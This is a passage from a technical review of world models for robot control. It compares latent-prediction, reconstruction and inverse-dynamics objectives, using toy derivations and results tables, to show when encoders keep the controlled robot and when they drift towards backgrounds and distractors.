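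- **Contrastive losses.** The predicted latent has to be closer to the true next latent than to the latents of other images, known as negatives.
- **Slowly updated target encoders.** A second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first encoder's, computes the targets. Training treats those targets as fixed, so it cannot lower the loss by moving them towards the predictions. *Dueling World Models* (2026) uses this guard. Maes and colleagues note that its theory is poorly understood, since in general it does not minimise any well-defined loss.

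These guards keep the latents of different images apart, but they don't determine which differences between the images the latents encode.

### A tie between the robot and the background

The three-patch scene shows what this freedom allows. Take a latent of one number with a variance of 1, as VICReg or SIGReg would require, so that the squares of the three weights add up to 1. Without the action, the best linear prediction of the next latent has an error of

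$$L_{\text{lat}} = 1 - (0.8\,w_r^2 + w_b^2)^2$$

Giving the predictor the action lowers this error by $0.36\,w_r^2$, the part of the next latent that the action explains.

| What the single number encodes | Error without actions | Error with actions |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0 |
| Robot | 0.36 | 0 |
| Moving distractor | 1 | 1 |
| Robot and background equally | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Robot and distractor equally | 0.84 | 0.66 |

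Latent prediction improves on reconstruction because its loss does not depend on the number of pixels and because the moving distractor becomes the worst thing to encode. Without actions, however, encoding the still background gives a lower loss than encoding the robot. With actions, the two losses are equal, because the action only removes the robot's disadvantage.

Small changes break the tie, usually in favour of the background. If the robot's motion is noisy, as in the earlier variant $r' = 0.8r + 0.36a + 0.48n$, the robot's error rises to 0.23 while the background's stays at zero. The result also depends on the starting point of training. If the robot makes up a share $p$ of the latent's variance and the background the rest, the error with actions is $0.04\,p(1-p)$, so training moves the latent towards whichever of the two it already encodes more strongly. If an untrained encoder gives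 every pixel a small random weight, the background starts with about 92% of the variance and the robot with 0.17%, so the number of pixels affects the result through the starting point.

A larger latent should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot is encoded. With two numbers, a linear encoder can reach zero error only by encoding both the robot and the background. A real background has more than one brightness, though, and 192 independent still details could fill all 192 numbers of LeWorldModel's latent. A nonlinear encoder needs fewer still details, because it can compute several uncorrelated numbers, such as $b$ and $b^2 - 1$, from a single still quantity.

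### The moving dot

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) identified this problem and tested it. Suppose each image contains Gaussian noise that stays fixed during an episode but differs between episodes. If the encoder copies some of the noise values into the latent and the forward model outputs its input unchanged, the prediction error is zero. VICReg's variance term is also zero if the noise is strong enough, and its covariance term is zero because the noise values are independent. The copied noise also minimises the contrastive loss of SimCLR, which compares the directions of latents, when there are unlimited negatives. Both methods can therefore reach their minimum loss with a latent that contains nothing about the agent.

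*H-JEPA* (2026), a paper on hierarchical world models, points out that this shows such an encoder is among the best solutions, but not that training prefers it. Sobal and colleagues addressed that question with experiments. They generated a million episodes of 17 images, each 28 by 28 pixels, in which actions moved a blurred dot around a square. They added either random pixel noise or photographs to the background, which either changed with every image or stayed fixed for the whole episode.

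Each model encoded only the first image and predicted the other 16 latents from the actions. Sobal and colleagues then used a linear probe to estimate the dot's position at every step. The latent had 512 numbers, far more than the two needed for the position. For each kind and strength of noise, they tried 100 settings of every method and ran the best setting three times.

| Training objective | Background changes every frame | Background fixed within an episode |
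|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction with VICReg or SimCLR | works, without retuning | fails |
| Pixel reconstruction | works, but needs retuning for pixel noise | works until the noise is well above the dot's brightness |
| Inverse model | works | works |

With a fixed background, reconstruction does better than latent prediction, the reverse of the usual ranking. Reconstruction probably did well because 512 numbers for 784 pixels left room for the dot as well as most of the noise. Latent prediction can reach zero loss without encoding the dot.

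In an appendix experiment, two more dots, each in its own colour channel, replace the noise. The actions move the first dot, the second moves at random, and the third stays still within an episode but changes place between episodes. The table shows the probe's error for each dot's position in a square with sides of length 1.

| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
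| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse model | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised with true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

This is a cleaner test than the noise, because all three dots take up about the same number of pixels. Both latent-prediction methods captured the stationary dot and did poorly on the controlled one, even though they received its actions. VICReg's latent was worse for the controlled dot than an untrained network's, so training had removed information that was there at the start. (No method could do much better than 0.18 on the random dot, because the probe had to read its later positions from predictions.)

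### Comparing images within an episode

Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that the moving dot is a toy problem, and they tested only two ways to prevent collapse. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) reproduced the SimCLR result and found the same failure in a different contrastive model, trained on real video of a swinging pendulum with added noise. As they made the noise more persistent, the probe's error rose steadily until it was close to that of guessing, and longer episodes did not help.

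Gulati and Nemenman trace the failure to the choice of negatives. Both models compared each predicted latent with latents from other episodes, and encoding the fixed noise lowered the loss because it helped tell the episodes apart. They instead took the negatives from other moments of the same episode, where all the images share the same noise, so encoding it no longer lowers the loss. With this change, for both the dot and the pendulum, the error under fixed noise was close to that of an encoder trained on the true positions.

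In the three-patch scene, the change in effect requires the latent to vary within an episode. This breaks the tie in favour of the robot, because the background stays fixed within an episode. The remaining errors were largest when the noise persisted for about as long as an episode, and they shrank as episodes got longer. The method also needs each episode to cover much of what the system can do. Another drawback, which the experiments did not measure, is that a goal that stays still during an episode is as useless for these comparisons as fixed noise.

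### Choosing features as a set

So far, we have compared things in the scene only by how well their own next values can be predicted. On that basis, latent prediction should drop a traffic light whose changes are random, as Pendharkar (2026) argues in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, object that the light's current colour helps predict other things, such as whether a waiting cyclist will ride off. A latent that includes the cyclist may therefore have a lower loss if it also includes the light.

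They work this out for sets of features. Let $Y_t$ be the current values of all the features in a set. Among the sets that exactly fill the latent's capacity, an ideally trained encoder represents the one with the greatest mutual information

$$I(Y_t;\, Y_{t+1})$$

which measures how much the set's current values reveal about its own next values. Maximising it is the same as minimising

$$H(Y_{t+1} \mid o_t) + I(o_t;\, Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t)$$

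The first term is the uncertainty about the set's next values that remains after seeing the whole current image. The second, which Levy and colleagues call predictive leakage, is the information about those values that the image contains but the set does not. A still background adds nothing to either term. A noisy TV adds to the first without reducing the second, so it stays out of the set. The traffic light also adds to the first term, but if the set includes the cyclist, adding the light can reduce the second term by more.

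The proof assumes that the guard against collapse works perfectly, so that every encoder's latents have the same Gaussian distribution. It also assumes that prediction errors are Gaussian with equal variance in every latent dimension. Without this second assumption, a lower prediction error guarantees only a higher lower bound on the mutual information.

Levy and colleagues tested the theory on collages of small photographs, using SIGReg and a latent of only three numbers so that the features had to compete for space. In the first test, a coloured patch served as the traffic light beside two photographs, one of which was replaced at each step. With probability $q$, the light's current colour determined which one was replaced, and otherwise the choice was random. Raising $q$ therefore made the current colour more informative about which photograph would stay. The light's next colour was always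 one of two equally likely colours, so including it added one bit of uncertainty whatever the value of $q$. Probes recovered the light's colour more accurately as $q$ increased.

The second test had two pairs of photographs, in which each photograph could be copied to its partner's place at the next step. When copying became more reliable in one pair, the latent represented that pair more strongly and the other more weakly, even though the other pair's behaviour had not changed. The third test enlarged the more predictable group from 2 to 16 photographs, too many for the latent to hold. The latent then represented the smaller, less predictable pair better, although this reversal was within the margin of error in one of three further settings.

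Two more tests examined whether training could be changed to influence what the latent kept. Training the latent to reconstruct one photograph also strengthened its partner, even though the partner was not a reconstruction target. This test used only one training run per setting. Supplying one photograph directly to the predictor usually strengthened its partner too. It also strengthened one photograph in the other pair and usually weakened the second, which the theory does not explain.

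The last test is relevant to agents because an action is also an input to the predictor. Levy and colleagues infer that actions should favour features the agent affects, but they did not test real actions. In the three-patch scene, supplying the action lowers the robot's error from 0.36 to 0, but the background's error was already zero, so the two only tie. Under the theory, actions therefore improve the agent's chances of winning but do not guarantee it.

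### Three games in which the agent disappears

Karmann and colleagues trained LeWorldModel, with actions as input, on three games. In Pong, the actions move both bats. In Dino, they make a dinosaur jump over cacti. In Golf, they move a ball past obstacles on a wooden surface, whose texture is the background. Leaving out speeds, at most eight numbers describe the scene at any moment in each game, while the latent has 192 dimensions. The table shows the error of a nonlinear probe, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

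| Training | Pong: bats | Pong: score | Dino: dinosaur | Dino: sky | Golf: ball | Golf: wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.093 | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.004 | 0.989 | 0.653 |
| LeWorldModel, default | 1.002 | 0.003 | 0.983 | 0.005 | 0.942 | 0.084 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.751 | 0.012 | 0.909 | 0.110 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

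With its default settings, LeWorldModel lost the controlled object in all three games and kept the slow or still content. In Pong it also lost the moving ball (0.999). Tuning the weight on SIGReg largely fixed this in Pong, but not in the other two games. The table shows only the end of training. Earlier in training on Dino, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 before rising back to 1. The training loss didn't show this, so detecting it required a probe.

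MotionJEPA, the method of Karmann and colleagues, adds a second encoder that receives the difference between two successive images. A small network predicts this encoder's output from the latents of the two images. Anything that stays still cancels out in the difference, so the latents have to encode what moves. The method needs no action labels, but it doesn't distinguish the agent from other moving things. It kept the drifting clouds in Dino (0.037), and a noisy TV would appear in the difference images too. Karmann and colleagues did not test it on random video backgrounds.

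Losing the agent also affects control. LeWorldModel acts by trying out action sequences in the model and choosing one whose final predicted latent is closest to the latent of a goal image. Karmann and colleagues replaced the plain backgrounds of its four standard tasks with a wood texture, cropped differently for each episode. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWorldModel on the same four tasks with their usual backgrounds. The table gives the success rates in percent.

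| Task | LeWorldModel, usual background | LeWorldModel, wood | MotionJEPA, wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 91.2 | 4.0 | 78.4 |
| Reacher | 84.8 | 5.2 | 71.2 |
| Two-Room | 84.0 | 28.8 | 99.6 |
| Cube | 66.4 | 43.6 | 78.0 |

The first column comes from a different lab, which used somewhat different training and planning settings, so small differences between the columns mean little. The drops on Push-T and Reacher are probably too large to be explained this way. A simpler remedy, similar to Gulati and Nemenman's, is to apply SIGReg across time as well as across episodes. This raised LeWorldModel's average with wood from 20.4% to 41.7%, compared with 81.8% for MotionJEPA. Adding an inverse model also helped a great deal.

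### Two moving balls

A moving object can also crowd out the one the agent controls. Zhu and colleagues studied a scene with one ball that bounces around by itself and another that moves only in response to actions. The task is to bring the controlled ball to a target without hitting the other one. They trained a small version of LeWorldModel on this scene and compared the distances between images' latents with the distances between each ball's positions in those images. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the ball that moved by itself and −0.0008 for the controlled ball. Planning four steps ahead succeeded in 1.1% of trials.

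Zhu and colleagues call such an encoder "lazy" rather than collapsed, because its latents vary widely but omit what the task needs. When they also trained the latent to predict the objects' positions, the correlation for the controlled ball rose to 0.43 and the success rate to 92.4%. A network of this size can therefore represent the controlled ball, but it did not learn to do so from latent prediction with SIGReg alone.

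The correlation is weaker evidence than a probe, because a latent can encode a position even when distances between latents don't reflect it. On Reacher, LeWorldModel had a correlation of 0.010 but succeeded in 84.8% of trials. In the two-ball scene, the planning failures make it more likely that the latent lacked usable information about the controlled ball.

The toy scene suggests a possible reason why the encoder kept the freely moving ball instead of the controlled one. The predictor receives several past latents, so it can work out where a freely moving ball is going. To predict the controlled ball, it also has to learn what the actions do. Until then, the controlled ball is as hard to predict as the toy scene's robot was without actions, with an error of 0.36 against zero. LeWorldModel's original design may make this worse, because Maes and colleagues set the parameters that bring in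 the action to zero at the start of training. By the time the predictor uses the action, the encoder may already have filled the latent with other information. None of these experiments tests this explanation.

### How much of the original claim holds

Latent prediction can encode a goal that the robot's actions do not move, although Raffin and colleagues summarized forward models as usually encoding the controlled robot but not such a goal. A goal that stays still during an episode and changes between episodes behaves just like a still background. Examples are Sobal and colleagues' stationary dot and the target in the Reacher task with the wood texture. Karmann and colleagues' nonlinear probes located the target in LeWorldModel's latent with an error of 0.052, compared with 0.126 for the tip of the arm that the agent controls.

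The first half of the claim holds under some conditions. A model that predicts images encodes the robot if its latent has capacity left after encoding the background. A model that predicts latents encodes the robot if little else in the scene is both predictable and different from episode to episode. Push-T with its usual plain background meets this second condition, which is why Maes and colleagues could read the agent's position from the latent accurately. Unpredictable noise doesn't violate the condition, as the moving-dot experiments with changing backgrounds showed.

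Good probe results from one laboratory room are therefore weak evidence about a robot trained in a hundred rooms. Researchers usually collect data in more rooms to make a policy robust to new scenery, but for a model that predicts latents, each new room also adds differences between episodes that the latent can encode instead of the robot.

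## Training forward and inverse models together

Latent prediction gives an encoder no particular reason to keep the robot. An inverse loss does, and several groups now train one encoder on both:

$$L = L_{\text{fwd}} + \lambda L_{\text{inv}}$$

Here $L_{\text{fwd}}$ is the latent-prediction loss, written $L_{\text{lat}}$ earlier, and $\lambda$ is a weight the researcher sets. Both losses train the encoder, whereas only the inverse loss did in Pathak and colleagues' curiosity system.

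The table gives both losses for the three-patch scene, with a latent of one number whose variance is 1.

| What the single number encodes | $L_{\text{fwd}}$ | $L_{\text{inv}}$ | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | $\lambda$ |
| Moving distractor | 1 | 1 | $1+\lambda$ |
| Robot and background equally | 0.01 | 0.05 | $0.01 + 0.05\lambda$ |
| Background, with 1% of the variance from the robot | 0.0004 | 0.10 | about $0.10\lambda$ |

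The forward loss alone doesn't distinguish between encoding the robot and encoding the background, but the inverse loss favors the robot. If the latent had only one dimension, the inverse loss alone would be enough to make it encode the robot. Adding the forward loss helps when the latent has more dimensions than it needs for the robot, because the forward model has to predict every dimension, including those the inverse model may not use.

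As with the inverse loss alone, though, a latent that is 99% background still avoids nine tenths of the penalty.

### What the joint loss leaves in the latent

Suppose the latent has two numbers, and the first already encodes the robot. If the second encodes the moving distractor, the forward loss rises by that number's variance, and the encoder can avoid this increase by making the number constant. If the second encodes the background, neither loss changes, so training does not remove the background.

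The forward loss barely penalizes encoding a distractor that moves predictably. If the correlation between a distractor's successive values is $\rho$, encoding it at unit variance adds $1-\rho^2$ to the forward loss. This is 0.75 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.19 for 0.9 and 0.02 for 0.99.

Encoding the background doesn't increase the training loss even without SIGReg. Adding SIGReg favors encoding it, because the encoder can no longer leave the second number constant, and using that number for the background increases the loss least.

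In its appendix, *H-JEPA* treats the general case by dividing image content into a background that stays constant within an episode, a foreground that the agent controls, and distractors that move unpredictably whatever the agent does. It then proves that no penalty on the overall distribution of latents, such as VICReg or SIGReg, can rule out an encoder that keeps only the background. If backgrounds vary continuously between episodes, an encoder can map them onto whatever distribution minimises the penalty, and the forward model can copy its input. The construction fails if every episode has the same background.

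The appendix derives a minimum for the forward loss, equal to the variance that would remain in the next latent even if the predictor knew the whole state of the scene and the action. This minimum is positive when the latent encodes an unpredictable distractor, and zero when it encodes the background or an agent whose actions have exactly predictable effects. The forward loss therefore doesn't favor encoding such an agent over the background.

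The inverse loss penalizes a latent that encodes only the background. The inverse model's best prediction from such a latent is the average action for that scene. If actions are scaled to unit variance and unrelated to the scene, the inverse loss is at least 1, as in the table above, so with $\lambda = 50$ it adds at least 50 to the total loss. This bound holds only if the latent contains no information about the agent.

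These results concern what the encoder must include. *H-JEPA* states that the inverse term "never penalizes keeping distractors". The paper counts a distractor that moves predictably, such as a clock or a fan, as background throughout.

If an encoder omits the tilt of a balancing pole, a controller using its output can't correct the tilt, which grows until the pole falls. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some linear systems, the latent prediction loss and SIGReg can both reach their minimum while the encoder discards every unstable direction, meaning every direction in which small deviations grow. The encoder keeps just the stable part of the state, whose next value depends only on its current value and the action.

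Their remedy is an inverse model that recovers a sequence of $H$ actions from the first and last latents. If the recovery is exact, the encoder must keep every direction of the state that the actions can reach within $H$ steps. Exact recovery is often impossible because different sequences can end in the same state, as "left, stay" and "stay, left" did on the ring of nine cells. In a linear model of the balancing pole, a controller stabilised the pole when it used the latent trained with this inverse loss, but not when it used the latent trained with SIGReg.

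### Dots, a triangle and four planning tasks

Ivashkov and colleagues removed SIGReg and relied on the inverse loss alone to prevent collapse. In their dot world, the encoder had 64 numbers available, and they counted how many principal components of the latents carried appreciable variance:

| Dots in the scene | Controllable dimensions | Components used |
|---|---|---|
| Two, controlled separately | 4 | 4 |
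| Two, moving together under one control | 2 | 2 |
| One controlled, one moving at random | 2 | 2 |
| Two controlled separately, a pair moving together, one moving at random | 6 | 6 |

With a single controlled dot and $\lambda = 0$, the encoder gave every image essentially the same latent.

In a second experiment, Ivashkov and colleagues used a triangle that always moved and turned, and varied which of these changes the model received as actions. They then trained a decoder on the frozen latents. When the actions included both movement and rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle at the correct angle. When the actions included only movement, it drew a blur in the right place, because the latent did not contain the angle.

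In both experiments, the uncontrolled features changed at random, so the forward loss penalised them. Neither experiment included a background that differed between episodes or a distractor that moved smoothly, which are the cases where the joint loss has no effect.

They also compared the method with SIGReg on LeWorldModel's four planning tasks, using the same encoder and forward model. In Two-Room, a dot has to reach a goal through a doorway. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to match a pose. The third task is Push-T. In the fourth, OGBench-Cube, a robot gripper has to move a cube to a target. The two methods did about equally well on the first three tasks. On OGBench-Cube, the model with the inverse loss succeeded in 84% of trials and the one with SIGReg in 59%.

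The result on OGBench-Cube is weak evidence about whether the latent contains the robot. As *CF-JEPA* explains, the actions in this task command the gripper's position directly, so a planner can succeed without seeing where the gripper is. Moving the camera so that the robot was out of view did not change success rates. The task instead tests the latent of the goal image.

Block orientation in Push-T was the one quantity that probes recovered clearly less well with the inverse loss than with SIGReg. A nonlinear probe explained 88% of its variance with the inverse loss and 99% with SIGReg, while a linear probe explained 66% and 93%. As in the earlier example of an arm pushing a block, the inverse loss does not require this information.

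The method also needs a different $\lambda$ for each task: 0.1 for Two-Room, 1 for OGBench-Cube, 5 for Reacher and 30 for Push-T. With the Two-Room value, planning on Reacher was close to random. A possible reason is that, without SIGReg, nothing in the objective fixes the scale of the latents. Shrinking them all lowers the forward loss but doesn't necessarily change the inverse loss, because the inverse model can scale them back up.

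### When actions change little of the image

In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) kept SIGReg and added an inverse loss. In their benchmark, SLIM, a small round pusher has to move one of several small objects to a coloured zone in a flat scene viewed from above. LeWorldModel solved 98% of their Push-T trials but only 3 of 1,200 on SLIM. Probes of its latent located the pusher with an error of 163 pixels in a scene 512 pixels wide, barely better than the error of about 165 pixels from always guessing the average position. The inverse loss reduced the probe error to 8.5 pixels and raised the success rate from 0.3% to 34.8%.

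The overall success rate combines four levels of difficulty. On the easiest, the pusher only has to reach the zone, and the improved model succeeded 99% of the time. On the medium level it succeeded 24% of the time, but a policy that ignores the goal and moves in one well-chosen direction succeeds 20% of the time. The third level is better evidence of deliberate pushing, because that policy never succeeds there and the model succeeded 16% of the time. Neither model solved any trial on the hardest level. The inverse loss restored information about the pusher's position and made navigation reliable, but pushing remained difficult.

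Strohm and colleagues then tested which part of the change was responsible. Their inverse model predicts the action twice, once from two encoded images and once from an encoded image and the forward model's prediction of the next latent. Only the first prediction trains the encoder.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.003 |
| With the inverse loss on predicted latents only | 0.010 |
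| With the inverse loss on encoded latents only | 0.298 |
| With both | 0.348 |
| With both, but with the recorded actions shuffled | 0.002 |
| Frozen pretrained encoder, no inverse loss | 0.048 |
| Frozen pretrained encoder, with both | 0.163 |

The second row and the two frozen-encoder rows come from one training run each, and the others are averages over three. About 85% of the improvement comes from the inverse loss on encoded latents. Shuffling the actions leaves the network and the amount of computation unchanged, so the improvement depends on the information in the actions. The frozen encoder, DINOv2, was not an adequate substitute for an encoder trained on the task's own actions, even though it had learned from a large collection of photographs.

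The scene was changed to find out why LeWorldModel failed. The table shows the share of the image that random actions changed in each prediction step, along with the success rates. Each success rate comes from one training run.

| Scene | Image changed | LeWorldModel | With the inverse loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.35% | 0.005 | 0.323 |
| Objects with twice the radius | 0.36% | 0.000 | 0.335 |
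| Lighter objects, larger and faster pusher | 1.10% | 0.100 | 0.558 |
| Largest pusher | 1.65% | 0.530 | 0.595 |

Doubling the objects' size made no difference because the pusher still rarely hit them. Strohm and colleagues conclude that object size doesn't matter, only how much of the image responds to actions. But the pusher's radius rose from 14 to 40 pixels in the last row, so the size of the controlled object may still matter.

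The prediction loss compares latents, so it does not depend directly on how many pixels change. The number of pixels could still matter through the starting point of training, as in the three-patch scene, but that would not explain every result. LeWorldModel might be expected to encode objects that rarely move, because they are almost slow features, yet probes could not locate them either. The coloured zones, which never move, may have taken up the latent's capacity instead, but the probes did not test for them.

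This fix did not work with a larger encoder. With 22 million parameters instead of 5.5 million and the same number of training epochs, the model with the inverse loss succeeded in only 3.3% of trials, although its predictions still depended on the actions.

### Robot videos from many rooms

The strongest test of the background problem uses DROID, a collection of videos of people controlling real robot arms, in which the room, lighting and objects change between episodes. *H-JEPA* trains LeWorldModel on these videos with and without an inverse loss. The paper scores the resulting plans without running them on a robot, by comparing the planned path of the gripper with the path the human operator took. A score of 100% is a perfect match, and 0% is no better than staying still.

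Without the inverse loss, the score peaked at about 8% during training and ended at −81%. By then, only about 1% of the latent's variance occurred within episodes, so the latent encoded little besides the scene. With the inverse loss, the score reached 31% and the within-episode share rose to 12%. Most of the variance still lay between episodes, which fits the theoretical result that the inverse loss adds information about the robot to the latent without removing information about the room. Some of that variance may instead reflect objects or arm positions that differ between episodes.

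These experiments conflict with the claim that an inverse loss is enough alone. A grid of 16 training runs varied the weights on SIGReg and the inverse loss, along with one other setting. Without SIGReg, the latent used the equivalent of at most 14 of its 384 dimensions, and planning was worse than staying still at every inverse weight. With SIGReg but no inverse loss, the latent used many dimensions, but planning still scored close to staying still. Planning worked well only when training used both. Each combination had one training run, but the pattern was the same across three inverse weights.

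*H-JEPA* also tests an alternative that needs no action labels, a reward for latents that change between images. In the three-patch scene, a small reward would favour the robot, because the background gets no reward and the distractor's prediction error exceeds its reward as long as the reward's weight is below one half. In general, the reward can separate the agent from a distractor only if a smaller fraction of the agent's motion than of the distractor's is unpredictable. On DROID, about 51% of the encoded motion was unpredictable, against 50% for a distractor redrawn at random in every frame, which left little room for a weight that would separate them. The reward stopped the forward model from just copying its input, but no weight gave plans clearly better than staying still.

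### A separate part of the latent for distractors

CF-JEPA gives the background somewhere else to go. It divides LeWorldModel's 192 numbers into 128 for controllable content, $z^c$, and 64 for everything else, $z^u$. One forward model predicts $z^c$ using the action, and another predicts $z^u$ without it. The loss is

$$L_{\text{fwd}} + \alpha L_{\text{inv}}(z^c) + L_{\text{adv}}(z^u) + 0.09\,L_{\text{SIGReg}}$$

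The adversarial term trains a small network to predict the action from $z^u$, while a reversed gradient trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. The planner uses only $z^c$.

In the three-patch scene, when $z^c$ and $z^u$ each hold one number, the best solution encodes the robot in $z^c$ and the background in $z^u$. The inverse term requires the robot in $z^c$, the adversarial term keeps it out of $z^u$, and SIGReg stops $z^u$ from being constant. But if $z^c$ has a second number, nothing stops it from encoding another detail of the background. SIGReg discourages $z^c$ and $z^u$ from duplicating each other, which helps only as long as $z^u$ has enough capacity to encode the distractors.

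The experiments in *CF-JEPA* add coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of the image at constant speed without covering the task. The dot worlds lacked this kind of predictable motion. The models were LeWorldModel, Ivashkov and colleagues' sensorimotor model and CF-JEPA, all trained and tested with the rectangles except in the rows marked "none".

| Task | Rectangles | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor model | CF-JEPA |
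|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | none | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Reacher | 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Push-T | none | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Push-T | 2 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Push-T | 64 | not tested | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Two-Room | none | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Two-Room | 2 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Two-Room | 32 | not tested | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| OGBench-Cube | none | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| OGBench-Cube | 2 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
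| OGBench-Cube | 128 | not tested | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Two small rectangles made LeWorldModel fail almost completely on Reacher and Push-T. The sensorimotor model, trained with an inverse loss, still worked with two rectangles on every task except Reacher, where the arm is thin and covers little of the image. Decoders trained on the frozen Reacher latents could redraw the arm from $z^c$, but not from the other two models' latents.

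The drop in performance on clean scenes is clearest for Reacher, where CF-JEPA scored 0.61 and LeWorldModel 0.86. The sensorimotor model scored 0.66, so much of this drop probably comes from the inverse objective rather than the split. On Push-T, the split itself seems to hurt performance. CF-JEPA scored higher with two rectangles than without any, and the model trained with rectangles also scored 0.87 on clean scenes. The paper's explanation is that clean Push-T has nothing uncontrollable to put in $z^u$, so SIGReg fills it with information the planner needs. In support, probes recovered the block's position and angle from $z^c$ more accurately after training with rectangles.

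OGBench-Cube does not require the planner to see the robot, so *CF-JEPA* adds a task that does. The planner must bring a cube to a target by controlling the joints of an arm that is already holding it, with 16 rectangles in view. When success meant bringing the cube within 6 cm of the target, CF-JEPA scored 0.83 and the sensorimotor model 0.79. Within 2 cm, the scores were 0.35 and 0.22, but CF-JEPA's score varied by 0.12 across three training runs, so its advantage is uncertain.

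### Comparing the studies

Unlike the sensorimotor model, CF-JEPA splits the latent and keeps SIGReg. The experiments did not include the design that Strohm and colleagues used, which has SIGReg and an inverse loss but no split. This omission is important because, on DROID, an inverse loss failed without SIGReg and worked with it. Some of CF-JEPA's robustness may therefore come from SIGReg.

The clean scores in the table above also come from different laboratories. *CF-JEPA* takes the scores for the two older models from their original papers, and LeWorldModel's score varies widely between groups. On OGBench-Cube with its usual background, Maes and colleagues report 74%, Zhu and colleagues 66%, and Ivashkov and colleagues 59%, using a version that predicts from one past latent instead of the original three. Strohm and colleagues obtained 8%, and 6% with their inverse loss, using images enlarged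 from 64 by 64 pixels. In Ivashkov and colleagues' comparison, adding the inverse loss raises the score 25 points above their own LeWorldModel result, but that is only 10 points above the result Maes and colleagues report.

The results may also depend on the weight given to the inverse loss. The sensorimotor model used the weights tuned for clean scenes even when rectangles were present, and CF-JEPA used a separate weight for each task, between 3 and 10. Strohm and colleagues used a weight of 1 throughout their main experiments, which makes their before-and-after comparison easier to interpret. On SLIM, lowering the weight to 0.1 cut success from 0.368 to 0.118 in single training runs.

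Someone training on a new robot may have no success rate for tuning this weight. Strohm and colleagues propose a check that needs only recorded data. The check feeds the forward model 32 random actions from the same starting latent, then divides the variance of the predictions by their average squared distance from that latent. All of their trained models with a ratio below about 0.05 failed at planning. Above that level, success rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.83, so the check can rule out a bad weight but cannot identify the best one.

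## Things the agent cannot control but needs to see

An inverse loss rewards an encoder for representing the robot, but many tasks also depend on things the robot cannot control, such as a target that changes place between episodes, a pedestrian or a traffic light. These are exogenous but relevant on the grid with the curtain and the plane. A latent that omits them can be robust to new scenery but useless for the task.

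### Why control is a poor guide to relevance

The argument for keeping only what the agent controls is that an agent can change its reward only by changing something in the world. Whatever it cannot change stays the same under every action, so it supposedly doesn't affect which action is best. An inverse model encodes what the actions change, so by this argument its latent should contain everything the policy needs.

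The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because something that is the same under every action can still determine which action is best. A traffic light is red whether or not the driver brakes, and the driver should brake because it is red. The claim about inverse models is also too strong, since a one-step inverse model can omit part of what the agent controls, as it did on the ring of nine cells.

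Adding a target to the three-patch scene puts a number on the loss. The target has 9 pixels, and its brightness $m$ has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. The agent now has to match the robot's next brightness $r'$ to it:

$$R = -(r' - m)^2 = -r'^2 - m^2 + 2r'm$$

Without the last term, the best action would bring $r'$ to zero regardless of the target, and the latent could omit $m$. This is the additive case in which Wang and colleagues allow dropping an exogenous factor. With the last term, the best action is $a = (m - 0.8r)/0.6$. A policy that sees the target earns 0 at every step, while one that doesn't averages at most −1.

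Suppose the images also contain a decoy patch that has the same size and pattern of change as the target but no effect on reward. If the agent acts at random, swapping the target and the decoy in every image leaves the statistics of the images and actions unchanged. A loss computed from images and actions alone therefore cannot favour the target over the decoy.

Better training cannot solve this, because the missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as the reward, the actions of somebody who was responding to the target, or a separate description of the task. The exception is an exogenous object that affects other visible things, as a traffic light affects a cyclist, because a decoy would not have those effects.

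An inverse loss favors encoding an obstacle that blocks the robot, because the obstacle affects how the robot moves. But a pedestrian affects how a car moves only on impact, so the loss doesn't favor encoding pedestrians unless the training data include collisions.

### Robots with a target that changes place

The robot experiments behind the original claim provide some early evidence. In *S-RL Toolbox*, Raffin and colleagues took observations with neighbouring latents and measured how far apart their true states were. The true state was the robot's position when the target was fixed, and the robot's position relative to the target when the target moved between episodes. In the second case, a small distance required the latents to contain information about both positions.

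| Latent | Car, fixed target | Car, changing target | Arm, fixed target | Arm, changing target | Real arm, fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 0.0099 | 0.0164 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0105 |
| Autoencoder | 0.0168 | 0.7213 | 0.0034 | 0.0027 | 0.0179 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.0161 | 0.1295 | 0.0032 | 0.0027 | 0.0177 |
| Inverse model | 0.0191 | 0.7703 | 0.0182 | 0.2705 | 0.0521 |
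| Forward model | 0.5111 | 1.1557 | 0.1425 | 0.2564 | 0.0796 |
| Forward and inverse | 0.0164 | 0.7467 | 0.0176 | 0.2705 | 0.0368 |

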